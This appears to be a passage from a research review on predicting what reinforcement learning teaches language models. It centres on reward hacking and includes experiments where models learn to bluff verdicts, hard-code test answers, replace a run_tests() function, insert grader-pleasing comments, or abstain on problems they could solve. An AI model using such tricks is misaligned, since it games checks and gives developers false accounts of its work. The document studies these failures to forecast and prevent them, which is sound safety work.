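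Kang and colleagues compared pass@1 and pass@64 on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B that had received different fine-tuning. Rank correlations with accuracy after reinforcement learning were 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1 and 0.92 to 0.98 for pass@64. The loss on held-out example solutions, which measures how poorly a model predicts them, was also a good predictor, but only for comparing models fine-tuned on the same data. Predicting the exact final accuracy was harder. In one set of Mistral models, a line fitted to the pass@64 values of half the models explained on average 57% of the variation in final accuracy among the other half, and this figure varied widely depending on how the models were split.

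The researchers left a third family, Qwen3, out of the correlations. Fine-tuning greatly improved its scores but hardly changed its results after reinforcement learning, so there was little to predict. The high correlations thus come from two model families and a single subject. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a compatible pattern in checkpoints from a model's initial training. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it.

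A success rate near zero is harder to interpret. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that combine several simple skills. Some models could perform every skill separately but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. After seeing a modest number of examples that combined the skills, they began to produce complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. Scoring the skills separately would have given an overly optimistic forecast.

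Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, asked the finer question of which problems a given model would learn to solve. The study covered 18 trained versions of two small base models and focused on competition problems that the base models solved in less than about 10% of attempts. Largely the same problems improved across runs by different groups with different algorithms and data. Duan used this agreement to calculate that any predictor's correlation with the average improvement could be expected to reach at most about 0.9.

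The starting policy's success rate reached only 0.19 for one base model and 0.29 for the other. The best predictors available before training, including a larger model's success rate and the probability the base model gave to a correct solution, explained 30% and 24% of the predictable variation. The improvements from a single earlier run of the same base model correlated with those of a new run at 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the advance signals combined. A team that has already trained a model once may therefore learn more from that run than from further samples of the starting policy. A run's results do not carry over well to other models, because the improvements of the two base models correlated at only 0.25.

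Duan's weak correlations and Kang and colleagues' strong ones are compatible. Kang and colleagues averaged over whole sets of problems, where unexpected results on single problems partly cancel out, and they predicted final accuracy, which depends partly on a model's starting ability. Within one data set, Duan also found that the advance signals predicted final accuracy better than improvement. They explained more than half of the predictable variation in final accuracy, about twice their share for improvement.

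### Average quality and particular strategies

Nearly all these studies evaluate a trained model by an average, such as its test score, its rating by voters or its reward from a proxy for human judgement. The average can rise while the model learns a trick on some prompts, and two models with the same average may have learned different things.

Accuracy has the same limitation. Suppose that two graders each misjudge 10 out of 100 test prompts. The first makes unrelated mistakes, while the second gives higher scores to any program that contains the comment "all tests pass", which appears in wrong answers to 10 of the prompts. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but a policy trained on the second can add the comment to every program it writes. Such differences could be one reason Wen and colleagues got such different results from proxies with similar accuracy, though random label errors are a less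 obvious source of these differences than a consistent bias would be.

Pass@k does not separate honest successes from rewarded tricks either. If a policy never solves a problem honestly but occasionally hard-codes the test answers, its pass@64 under the flawed tests can still be high. That high score correctly indicates that training has something to reinforce, but not what it is. Qu recommends checking a sample of the successful answers by hand, and treating a high pass@k as suspicious if the model fails tests of the skills that the task should require. The model may have found a shortcut or memorised the answer, or the skill tests may be faulty.

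A correlation study can forecast a trick if someone labels that trick in outputs from both before and after training. The study of leaky Python tests made such measurements for wrong programs as a group, not for individual tricks.

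## Controlled experiment: comparing the expected payoffs of honesty and bluffing

The most direct way to test a forecast about strategies is to list the strategies, score them before training, and count how often the model uses each one afterwards. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) did this in *Honesty Is a Race* with two strategies, honesty and bluffing. They trained small models on tasks where one answer always earns a modest reward and the other earns a reward only sometimes. They then checked whether each strategy's average reward before training predicted which one the model would end up using.

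### The task and the simple forecast

The main task uses propositional Datalog, a small logic language. Each prompt states some facts, some rules and a goal, and the model must decide whether the goal follows. It should support the answer "derivable" with a proof and the answer "underivable" with a refutation, which lists the statements that do follow to show that the goal is not among them. A program checks the proof or refutation, which is called a certificate.

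A valid proof earns 1, a valid refutation earns r, and a failed refutation earns nothing. Answering "derivable" without a valid proof still earns a smaller amount, b. When the goal does not follow, no valid proof exists, but the model can bluff by answering "derivable" and earn b every time. The honest answer earns r only if its refutation is valid, which happens at some rate p.

The honest answer therefore scores pr on average, and the bluff scores b. The simplest forecast is that the model will stay honest if pr/b is above 1 and learn to bluff if it is below 1. Suppose p is 0.77 and b is 0.5. If r is 0.6, the ratio is 0.77 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.92, so the forecast is bluffing. If r is 0.7, the ratio is 1.08, so the forecast is honesty. A valid refutation scores higher than a bluff in both cases, so a ranking based on the best output of each kind would forecast honesty both times.

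The forecast follows from the advantages in a single group. Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of n outputs with k bluffs, a bluff has an expected advantage of (n − k)/n × (b − pr), and an honest attempt has k/n × (pr − b). Whichever strategy has the higher average reward gains on the other, however rare it is. This case is simpler than the earlier coding example, where full solutions could gain on hard-coding only because partial and empty answers kept the average reward low.

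### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the forecast in seven conditions. Four used a Datalog model with 3 billion parameters, on problems whose proofs are two or three levels deep. At each depth, the researchers trained one version directly and "sharpened" another first, giving it extra training that rewarded only valid certificates. Sharpening raised p.

In the two conditions that use code, the model reads a short program and answers either "correct", which earns 0.3 whether or not it is true, or "buggy", which earns r if the model also supplies an input that exposes the bug. The checker runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares the results.

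The last condition uses grade-school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to all three rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, so this is equivalent to a guaranteed reward of λ for "I don't know", 1 + λ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here a collapse means that the model says "I don't know" to problems it could solve.

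The researchers estimated p by sampling from each starting policy. For Datalog, they sampled 8 outputs for each of 2,000 new underivable problems. They then trained at ratios above and below 1 and measured how often the model gave the honest verdict on held-out problems. The table shows the closest ratios at which all runs with the checker collapsed and at which all of them survived.

| Condition | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
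|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | – | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths, abstention | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. Of the six conditions with both ends of a bracket, four have brackets that contain 1 and two have brackets entirely below it. The clear errors were therefore all models that stayed honest when they were predicted not to.

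The collapses were fast and nearly complete. At a ratio of 0.80, the depth-2 model went from 99% honest before training to 1–2% by step 40. On maths, a penalty well past the threshold led the model to abstain on at least 99% of held-out problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

Some of these tests are weak. Most bracket endpoints come from a single run, and the code results locate the threshold only to within a factor of two. At a ratio of 1.25, the two code models ended 39% and 49% honest and were still recovering, so they had neither collapsed nor clearly become honest.

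The researchers trained the two depth-3 models with the same reward, so any given output would have earned the same score in either run. But the unsharpened model had a ratio of 0.92, and its three seeds ended 20–47% honest. The sharpened model had a ratio of 1.07 because its refutations were valid more often, and its three seeds ended 78–82% honest. A forecast therefore needs to include the starting policy's success rate as well as the reward.

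### A checker against a lottery

To find out why some runs stayed honest at payoff ratios below 1, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a random reward. On underivable problems, an honest verdict received reward r with probability p, whether or not its refutation was valid, and a bluff always received b. Before training, honest answers therefore had the same average reward as they did with the checker.

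At a ratio of 0.95, the researchers trained the depth-2 model for 160 steps with four seeds under each scheme. Honesty fell at first in all eight runs. In the four runs with the checker, it dropped to 6–48%, then recovered to 68–85% by the end. The four lottery runs ended at 0–1%. The two schemes thus produced opposite results despite equal average scores before training. The results also depend on when honesty is tested, since one of the runs with the checker was 6% honest at step 80 and 81% honest at step 120.

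The lottery differs from the checker in the same way that the busy server differs from the slow programs in the earlier coding example. The checker always rewards the same refutations, so training can favour the kinds that work. Training can't do this with the lottery, which rewards good and bad refutations alike.

With the checker, the success rate on new problems rose from 0.77 to 0.86–0.87, which raised the ratio from 0.95 to about 1.06. Under the lottery, the success rate stayed near its starting value while the model made many attempts. To test whether the success rate rose only because the model was choosing problems it already found easy, the researchers compared its attempts with the starting policy's results on the same problems. By the end of training, attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than at the start. About 11 of those points came from better refutations and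 1 from the choice of problems.

### A race between improving and bluffing

Below the threshold, training on any group that contains both strategies favours the bluff on average, so honest attempts become rarer. But those attempts are the model's only practice at refutation. Honesty recovers if the success rate passes b/r (about 0.81 at a ratio of 0.95) while honest attempts are still common. If they disappear first, there are none left to reinforce, and the collapse appears to be permanent.

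This makes single runs hard to predict near the threshold. At 0.93, one of two seeds recovered within 100 steps. The two runs looked alike for the first 30 steps. After that, the run that eventually recovered fell faster at first, but it began to rise at about step 60 while the other kept falling.

Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of this race to estimate the odds. It assumes that the success rate rises in proportion to the share of answers that are honest attempts, up to a limit. They fitted its constants to runs at other ratios and tried two versions of the update rule. For the depth-2 model with the checker, it gave these chances of ending at least 60% honest:

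| Ratio | Steps | Predicted chance | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.93 | 100 | 0.15 or 0.59 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.95 | 160 | 1 | 4 of 4 |

The two versions fitted the other runs equally well but disagree widely at 0.93, where the odds matter most.

For the depth-3 model at 0.92, the researchers recorded a forecast before the runs had finished. It gave each of three seeds with the checker a 4% or 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, depending on the version of the simulation, and predicted that all three lottery seeds would collapse. None of the checker seeds recovered, and all the lottery seeds collapsed. The simple threshold would also have forecast bluffing in all six runs, so this result is little evidence that the simulation is better. The simulation also correctly predicted that the runs with the checker would stay more honest than the lottery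 runs, which they did from step 60 on. However, the lottery runs lost honesty faster than predicted. By step 40, they were only 1–3% honest, while the two versions had predicted medians of 25% and 11%.

### The pull from problems where the unchecked answer is right

The simple comparison cannot explain why some runs above the threshold also became less honest at first, because it considers only the problems on which bluffing is possible. Training also includes derivable goals and correct programs, on which the unchecked verdict is right. The model learns from these problems to stop answering "underivable" or "buggy", and this carries over to problems where those answers are correct.

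Let h be the probability that the model answers "buggy" on a given program. The program's group can change the verdict only if it contains both answers, so its influence is proportional to h(1 − h), which is 1/4 when h = 1/2 and zero when the model always gives the same verdict. Let W_t be the sum of h(1 − h) over buggy programs and W_o the sum over correct ones. Let q be the average success rate on buggy programs, weighted by h(1 − h), and c the reward the model loses by calling a correct program buggy.

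The buggy programs then push the model towards answering "buggy" with strength W_t(qr − b), and the correct ones push against it with strength W_o c. The second push affects the verdict on buggy programs only to the extent that the model's parameters link the two. The researchers measured this link, s, from the model's gradients. It is 0 if updates on correct programs leave verdicts on buggy ones unchanged, and 1 if the model's verdicts on all programs move together. A training step makes the model more honest when W_t(qr − b) is greater than s W_o c, or

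qr/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s W_o c / (W_t b).

For the Qwen coder, s is 0.89, W_o/W_t is 1.04, and c equals b, so κ is about 0.92. Honesty should therefore rise from the first step only if qr/b is above 1.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate p, pr/b must be above about 2.1, more than twice the simple threshold.

This pull weakens as the model's verdicts on the correct programs become consistent, because W_o shrinks. In a run between the two thresholds, honesty should therefore fall and then recover, as long as enough honest attempts remain. On depth-2 Datalog, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to 84–94%, then rose to 94–98%. The drop was much larger on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the Qwen coder correctly labeled 66% of buggy programs before training, almost none from step 20 to step 60, and 39% by step 100.

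In another run at the same ratio, the researchers removed the correct programs from training, and the dip disappeared. By step 10 the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% in the original run. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy, because the correct programs, which had caused the dip, were also the only examples that taught it when "buggy" was wrong.

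The condition predicts the direction of each step, but not exactly when honesty will start to rise. In five Datalog runs, the pull towards bluffing had weakened enough by steps 11 to 18 for the condition to predict a rise, but honesty did not start to rise until steps 29 to 34. One reason is that the optimiser averages recent gradients, so the early pull towards bluffing continued for a while. Even after allowing for this, the prediction was 4 to 8 steps too early.

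### Paying too much for honesty

If the reward for catching bugs is very high, the push towards answering "buggy" can also spread from buggy programs to correct ones. This happens when qr/b exceeds 1 + W_o c / (s′ W_t b), where s′ measures how strongly updates on buggy programs affect verdicts on correct ones. For both code models, the resulting upper limit on pr/b is about 2.2.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained each code model once below the ceiling and once above it:

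| Model | pr/b | Correct programs called correct, before | After 100 steps | Buggy programs called buggy, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | 2 | 80% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen coder | 3 | 80% | 45% | 93% |
| Phi-3.5 | 2 | 74% | 78% | 66% |
| Phi-3.5 | 3 | 74% | 52% | 87% |

At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs called correct had fallen even lower within the first 40 steps, to 13% for the Qwen coder and 30% for Phi. These four runs support a ceiling between 2 and 3, but they do not show that it is 2.2.

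Calling a correct program buggy earned no reward in any of these runs, because no input can expose a bug that does not exist. This answer had the lowest possible score on those prompts, but it became more common there anyway because the same verdict earned high reward on other prompts. So an answer's low score on one kind of prompt is not enough to predict that the model won't learn to give it there.

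For the Qwen coder with b at 0.3, the measured values put the ratio at which honesty rises from the start at about r = 0.86 and the ceiling at about 0.88. A developer could hardly aim for such a narrow range, and would probably have to accept either an early dip in honesty or some false accusations. The range is also narrow on depth-2 Datalog, but its ceiling is near 4, above every ratio the researchers tried.

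### Starting generously and then cutting the reward

A model that has already improved, and has settled its verdicts on the other problems, should be able to stay honest with a lower reward. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the depth-2 model with the checker for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut r to the level that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. By then the model's success rate was 0.87, so its ratio was 1.06, and it stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps. When the first 100 steps used the lottery instead, the success rate did not improve. After they switched to the checker and made the same cut, the model fell to 29% honest before recovering to 83%.

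The sharpened depth-3 model is a second test of this schedule, since sharpening rewards only valid certificates. It stayed at least 67% honest throughout, at a reward where the unsharpened model's honesty fell to 4–15%. It also had 200 extra training steps, so the comparison does not show that the schedule is the best use of a fixed amount of training. It does show that a forecast based on the original model's success rate can become out of date during training, even if the reward for each output stays the same. A team that plans to change the reward during a run should first measure the success rate again.

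### How far the threshold applies

Results from other tasks are consistent with predictions made by comparing average payoffs. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on a maze task where it could earn 1 for reaching the goal or a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square. When retreating earned 0.4, GRPO soon taught the network to retreat every time. The paper found that the network could learn a useful policy if the safe reward was lower than the network's success rate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proved, in a simplified model with two rewards of equal size, that GRPO converges to the behaviour that earns its reward more reliably, even if the other behaviour is more common at first. In one of the paper's runs, a model rewarded for both correctness and brevity answered a maths problem with a short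 wrong guess.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a related rule for unreliable checkers. Training improves the policy if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and makes it worse if the reverse is true. They treat these acceptance rates as fixed, but the success rate in the Datalog runs rose during training.

A similar race may explain an earlier result on logic puzzles. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) penalised wrong answers and let the model abstain. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles near step 80 but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. They interpreted the temporary rise in abstention as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the model's answers may have improved just in time to keep it from abstaining on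 everything, which a lottery control could test.

Forecasts based on the first push have also worked beyond these two-way choices. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the sign of the average initial push on hacks to predict whether a system of audits would suppress hacking. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs, although the size of the push did not reliably rank the systems. Wang and colleagues predicted how edits to a reward model would change the length and formatting of answers. They got the direction after 200 steps right for all 20 changes on which every starting policy agreed.

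The exact threshold depends on the training recipe. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that if GRPO divided advantages by the standard deviation, the threshold for the depth-2 model would move from pr/b = 1 to about r = b. In the opening example, where r = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the forecast would change from bluffing to honesty. They did not test this prediction by training a model this way.

The experiments are also small, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and runs of at most 200 steps. More importantly, the researchers knew both strategies in advance and built the bluff into the reward. The success rate was easy to measure because the starting policies attempted the honest answer most of the time. In an ordinary coding environment, a team would first have to discover the bluff, and a third strategy that earned more reward than either could make the comparison irrelevant.

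## Controlled experiments: starting frequency, training recipe and the time a hack takes to spread

The models in the honesty experiments already used both strategies often enough for training to compare them. Many hacks start out much rarer, so a team that expects one to take over eventually still needs to know when. Prime Intellect studied this by rewarding a small model for using an arbitrary word, and found that common words took over sooner than rare ones. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that uses other training runs to predict when coding hacks will start.

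### A reward for an arbitrary word

Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, on writing tasks with two rewards. The visible reward measures how well a text follows the instructions. The hidden reward is 1 if the text contains a chosen word and 0 otherwise, and the prompt never mentions this reward. If w is the weight of the hidden reward, the total is

(1 − w) × visible + w × hidden.

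A program can determine exactly which outputs contain the hack by checking for the word. Each run had 100 steps, and one run took 30 minutes and cost $0.64.

To test the effect of starting frequency, the researchers asked the model for a story about an ancient forest, with no other constraints, and rewarded a different word in each run.

| Word | Starting frequency | Steps until half of the stories used it |
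|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Above about 1%, each doubling of the starting frequency saved three to five steps. The results for "forgotten" and "midnight" fit a rule in which the odds of using the word grow by about 25% per step, the kind of growth the natural gradient produces. Under the ordinary gradient, where the update depends on probability times advantage, "midnight" would have taken about four times as long as "forgotten", but it took only 1.6 times as long.

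The rare words took longer to spread than the 25% rule predicts, which is 23 steps for "ocean", 25 for "copper" and 28 for "Tuesday". Sampling probably explains part of the delay. With 128 outputs per step, a word with a frequency of 0.16% appears about once every five steps, and training cannot reinforce it in the steps where it doesn't appear.

The exact relation at low frequencies is uncertain. The published percentages match 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 occurrences in 640 samples. If Prime Intellect measured them this way, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story, and the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%. The table also reports only one onset per word, so it does not show how much the onset would vary between seeds.

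Prime Intellect concludes that no starting frequency above zero is low enough to be safe, and that rare hacks just take longer to spread. The experiment supports this for words that appear about once in several hundred outputs. It did not include a hack with a frequency of one in a million, and even "Tuesday" appeared in just under half the stories by the end of the run.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

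In another set of runs, the model had to write a short text about the benefits of exercise, and the hidden reward was for the word "silver". The prompt listed formal requirements, such as exactly five sentences, no commas and all lower case. Between runs, Prime Intellect changed only how these requirements counted towards the visible reward.

| Visible reward | How it developed | Steps until half of the texts used "silver" |
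|---|---|---|
| 1 only if the text meets every requirement | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if the text meets any requirement | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

All five runs used the same starting policy and prompt, so "silver" had the same starting frequency in each, yet onset ranged from 38 to 77 steps. The hack spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or trivial, and more slowly when the model could still improve at it.

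Prime Intellect explains this as competition for a limited training signal. If every output in a group gets the same visible reward, only the hidden word can produce a difference in advantage. Visible differences could slow the hack when advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose w is 0.2 and one output in a group of sixteen contains "silver". If the visible rewards are all equal, its advantage after the division is 3.9. If they have a standard deviation of 0.15, its advantage is about 1.4 on average. Without the division, its advantage would average 0.19 in both cases.

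There are too few runs to establish how large this effect is. The two runs in which the visible reward rose gradually differ by 19 steps, more than the 11-step difference between the average over all requirements and the easiest requirement alone.

The hack became stronger when the researchers added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", even though this rules out "silver". They think this happened because the rule is hard to follow in ordinary English, so the visible reward soon stopped rising and the hidden word became the main way to gain reward. The hack could also still raise the total reward: if the rule was one of ten equally weighted requirements and w was 0.2, using "silver" would lose 0.08 for breaking the rule and gain 0.20 for including the word. Scoring two texts that differ only in this word would show this net gain, but not that the new rule would make the hack spread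 sooner.

An instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours also backfired. The 1B model began hacking at step 41 with the instruction and at step 64 without it, and a 3B model began at step 53 instead of 66. Mentioning metals may have made "silver" more likely, even though the instruction prohibited it. A team could test this by sampling the starting policy with and without the instruction.

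### Why starting frequency is not enough

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs of 33 recipes, totalling more than 19.3 million outputs. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode problems with one of two loopholes. In the set-up from the grid-colouring example, the model can hard-code answers to the visible tests. In the other, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but is not shown the function's code. The model can write its own version, and the grader gives full reward if the solution passes that version.

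*Steering RL Training*, an earlier study of this kind of loophole, found that Qwen3-4B exploited it or tried to in 0.09% of outputs before training, but learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps. After training, 79% of its outputs on test problems were hacks, and another 14% solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests.

In the runs by Deng and colleagues, policies that hacked more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner. This is compatible with the word experiment because the two studies varied different things. Prime Intellect changed only the word, keeping the model, prompt and recipe fixed, and the forest story had no other requirements that could compete with the word. Deng and colleagues compared policies that can differ in many ways, on nearly a thousand problems where an honest solution earns as much as a hack. When Prime Intellect kept the word fixed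 and changed the visible reward, it also found that the same starting frequency could lead to very different onset times.

*Countdown-Code* also found an effect of frequency within each model. Its task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but the model can also edit the problem or the test. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 example solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. In all three models, hacking rose most slowly when 5% of the examples were hacks.

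Differences between models were much larger. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to hack even after fine-tuning on examples that included hacks, although the same treatment led Qwen2.5-7B to hack more than 96% of the time. A relation between starting frequency and onset time measured on one model may therefore predict onset poorly in another.

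When a hack starts to spread also depends on what else tends to appear in the outputs that contain it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted four biases in a language model judge. Each bias added 0.5 to an answer's score if the answer praised itself, contained a blessing, used particular words or followed a particular format, respectively. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on general instructions and on health questions.

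Six of the eight runs led to hacking, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. The researchers defined onset by the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature. They compared onset with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the feature among good answers divided by its odds among the rest. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in the rest, and it took more than 450 steps to take hold on both sets of prompts. Blessings in health answers were about equally common in both groups and took 68 steps. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset, calculated from the six runs that led to hacking, is −0.83.

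This may be because advantages depend on total reward, so lower quality can offset a bonus. If answers with self-praise score 0.3 lower on quality than other answers, a bonus of 0.5 puts them only 0.2 ahead. An average score for each strategy would include this difference, but a hand-written example that adds self-praise to an excellent answer would not. Wang and colleagues measured the odds ratio over the first 60 steps of training, so a forecaster would need to check that samples from the starting policy give similar values. Wang and colleagues suspect that the biases in the two runs without hacking were too rare for the model to find in the time available.

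### Counting the groups in which a rare strategy succeeds

Deng and colleagues found that increasing the number of outputs per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64 could make hacking start earlier. However, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found that larger groups of outputs made a model less likely to learn a rare behaviour.

Researchers trained small models from scratch to play a text puzzle in which a familiar tool usually works. After it has failed twice, the player should switch to another tool, but the researchers made this switch rare in the games the models first learned from. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for solving the puzzle. In most runs, the model learned to switch either for all nine test rules or for none.

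The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. The researchers calculated this number by adding each group's chance of containing such an attempt, using the model's success rates before reinforcement learning. With about 10 expected successful groups, the model had a one-in-ten chance of learning the behaviour. The chance rose to even odds with 35 groups and nine in ten with 80.

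Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of attempts fixed, so larger groups meant fewer groups. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Deng and colleagues instead kept 16 prompts per step, so larger groups meant more outputs in total.

For a hack with a starting frequency of 1%, the expected numbers for a single step are:

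| Prompts per step | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Expected groups with a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 256 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 7.6 |

Quadrupling the group size therefore makes the hack appear in about three times as many groups if the number of prompts stays the same, but in about 20% fewer groups if the total number of outputs stays the same.

The count also explains how a behaviour can seem impossible to learn and then appear in a longer run. When the switch made up 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions in the original games, no run of ordinary length learned it, and training made it rarer. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted.

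The threshold of 35 does not transfer to other tasks. Even in the puzzle, lower learning rates raised it two- or threefold, and a strong KL penalty or division by the standard deviation raised it by about half. The count also uses success rates from before training, so it doesn't include what the model learns during training. When the model saw fewer problems more often, with the same number of groups, it learned to switch more often than the count predicted.

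### How SimHack simulates a run

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to include such changes during training. For each prompt, it tracks the shares of outputs that are correct, hacks or anything else, without running the language model.

For the run_tests() loophole, the researchers estimated the starting shares from 1,024 outputs per prompt. A simulated run then repeats these steps:

1. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next training step.
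2. For each prompt, draw the recipe's number of outputs at random according to the current shares. With 16 outputs, for example, the draw might be 3 correct, 1 hack and 12 others.
3. Calculate each output's advantage from the rewards in its group, including the division by the standard deviation.
4. Use these advantages to change the shares for every prompt, including prompts that were not part of the step.

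The changes apply to the logarithm of each behaviour's odds against the "other" category. Suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct outputs, 1% hacks and 79% other outputs. If the simulated training has added 1 to the log-odds of correct outputs and 3 to those of hacks, the shares are now 35%, 13% and 52%.

Let Δ be the amount added so far for one behaviour on one prompt. The sampled outputs produce an update signal

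g = A × Δ + b,

where b is a direct push and A strengthens or weakens the change that has already taken place. SimHack averages this signal with those from earlier steps, much as real optimisers do, multiplies the result by a factor for the learning rate, and adds it to Δ.

SimHack uses real training runs, called reference runs, to learn how to calculate A and b. It gives each behaviour on each prompt two short lists of numbers, one for how the behaviour influences others and one for how it responds to them. To calculate the effect of one behaviour on another, SimHack multiplies the first behaviour's influence list by the second's response list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. A successful hack on one problem can therefore raise the simulated hacking rate on a problem the model has not practised. The fitting procedure chooses the lists that make the recorded outputs of the reference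 runs most likely.

The simulation has random draws, so repeating it gives a range of onsets. Deng and colleagues ran it 100 times for each recipe.

### How accurate the predictions were

In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to predict onset for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model. These recipes differed in prompt order, number of outputs per prompt and learning rate. For comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict onset in five others.

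| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Error in the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation across the eight recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

SimHack, a simulator fitted to a smaller model, could give better predictions than real runs of the target recipe because it can average over 100 simulated runs, while five real runs give only a noisy median.

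Both methods have an error of exactly zero on the recipe with a low learning rate, which lowers their average errors across the eight recipes. These zeros would be expected if none of the real or simulated runs reached onset, because Deng and colleagues count such runs as reaching it on the last step. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs, and SimHack is more accurate on six of the remaining seven recipes.

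SimHack's advantage is smaller for early stopping. A team that wants to stop before most runs begin to hack needs the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. The researchers' error measure penalises late forecasts of this step four times as heavily as early ones. By this measure, SimHack is barely better than five real runs, and it is worse on three of the eight recipes.

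All eight recipes used the same starting policy and the same reward, so neither candidate scores nor starting frequencies could have ranked them.

SimHack saves computing power only if a team wants to compare several recipes. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, nearly as much as three runs of the larger model. Estimating the starting shares also required about a million outputs from the larger model, as many as twenty 200-step training runs would generate, although generating text takes less computing power than training on it. After that, simulating each additional recipe takes almost none if it uses the same starting policy.

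### Changing the order of the prompts

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to look for a curriculum (an order of training prompts) that would delay hacking. They designed several by hand, simulated them, and picked the four that looked most promising. They then trained real models on these four and four simpler curricula: random order, easy problems first, problems with the most hacking first, and problems with the most hacking last.

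Onset came 96.6% later on average with the four selected curricula. Before onset, their share of correct solutions without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight curricula, the predicted and actual onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

The experiment does not show how much of the delay is due to the simulator. The researchers had designed the candidates to delay hacking, and they did not train models on the ones that SimHack ranked lower, so those candidates might also have done better than the simple curricula.

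Starting with easy problems, a common way to speed up learning, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens because the hard problems come late in training. The model rarely solves those honestly, so a hack has few honest solutions to compete with. Prime Intellect found the same pattern when it made the visible reward almost impossible to earn.

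### Hacks that carry over to other prompts

In the set-up with visible examples, a prediction based only on starting frequencies would have been wrong. Before training, many of the programs that passed only the visible examples were ordinary wrong solutions that happened to work on them, while clear hard-coding was much rarer. Both earned 3.5 points, but hard-coding came to dominate.

A likely reason is that hard-coding works in much the same way on every problem, so reward on any of them can reinforce it, while a wrong algorithm usually fits only one. SimHack's fitted values give some support to this explanation. Deng and colleagues ranked the prompts by how strongly a rewarded hack on each would increase hacking on the rest. The grid-colouring problem, where the hack was to memorise answers, ranked first. The hacks on the next two prompts were also shortcuts, including a program that returned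 its input unchanged for every value except 1.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) found a similar difference between general habits and specific solutions. After reinforcement learning on physics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored higher on new problems because it finished more of its answers within the length limit. The answers it finished were no more likely to be right. Finishing in time helps on every problem, but knowing how to set up one physics problem may not help with the next.

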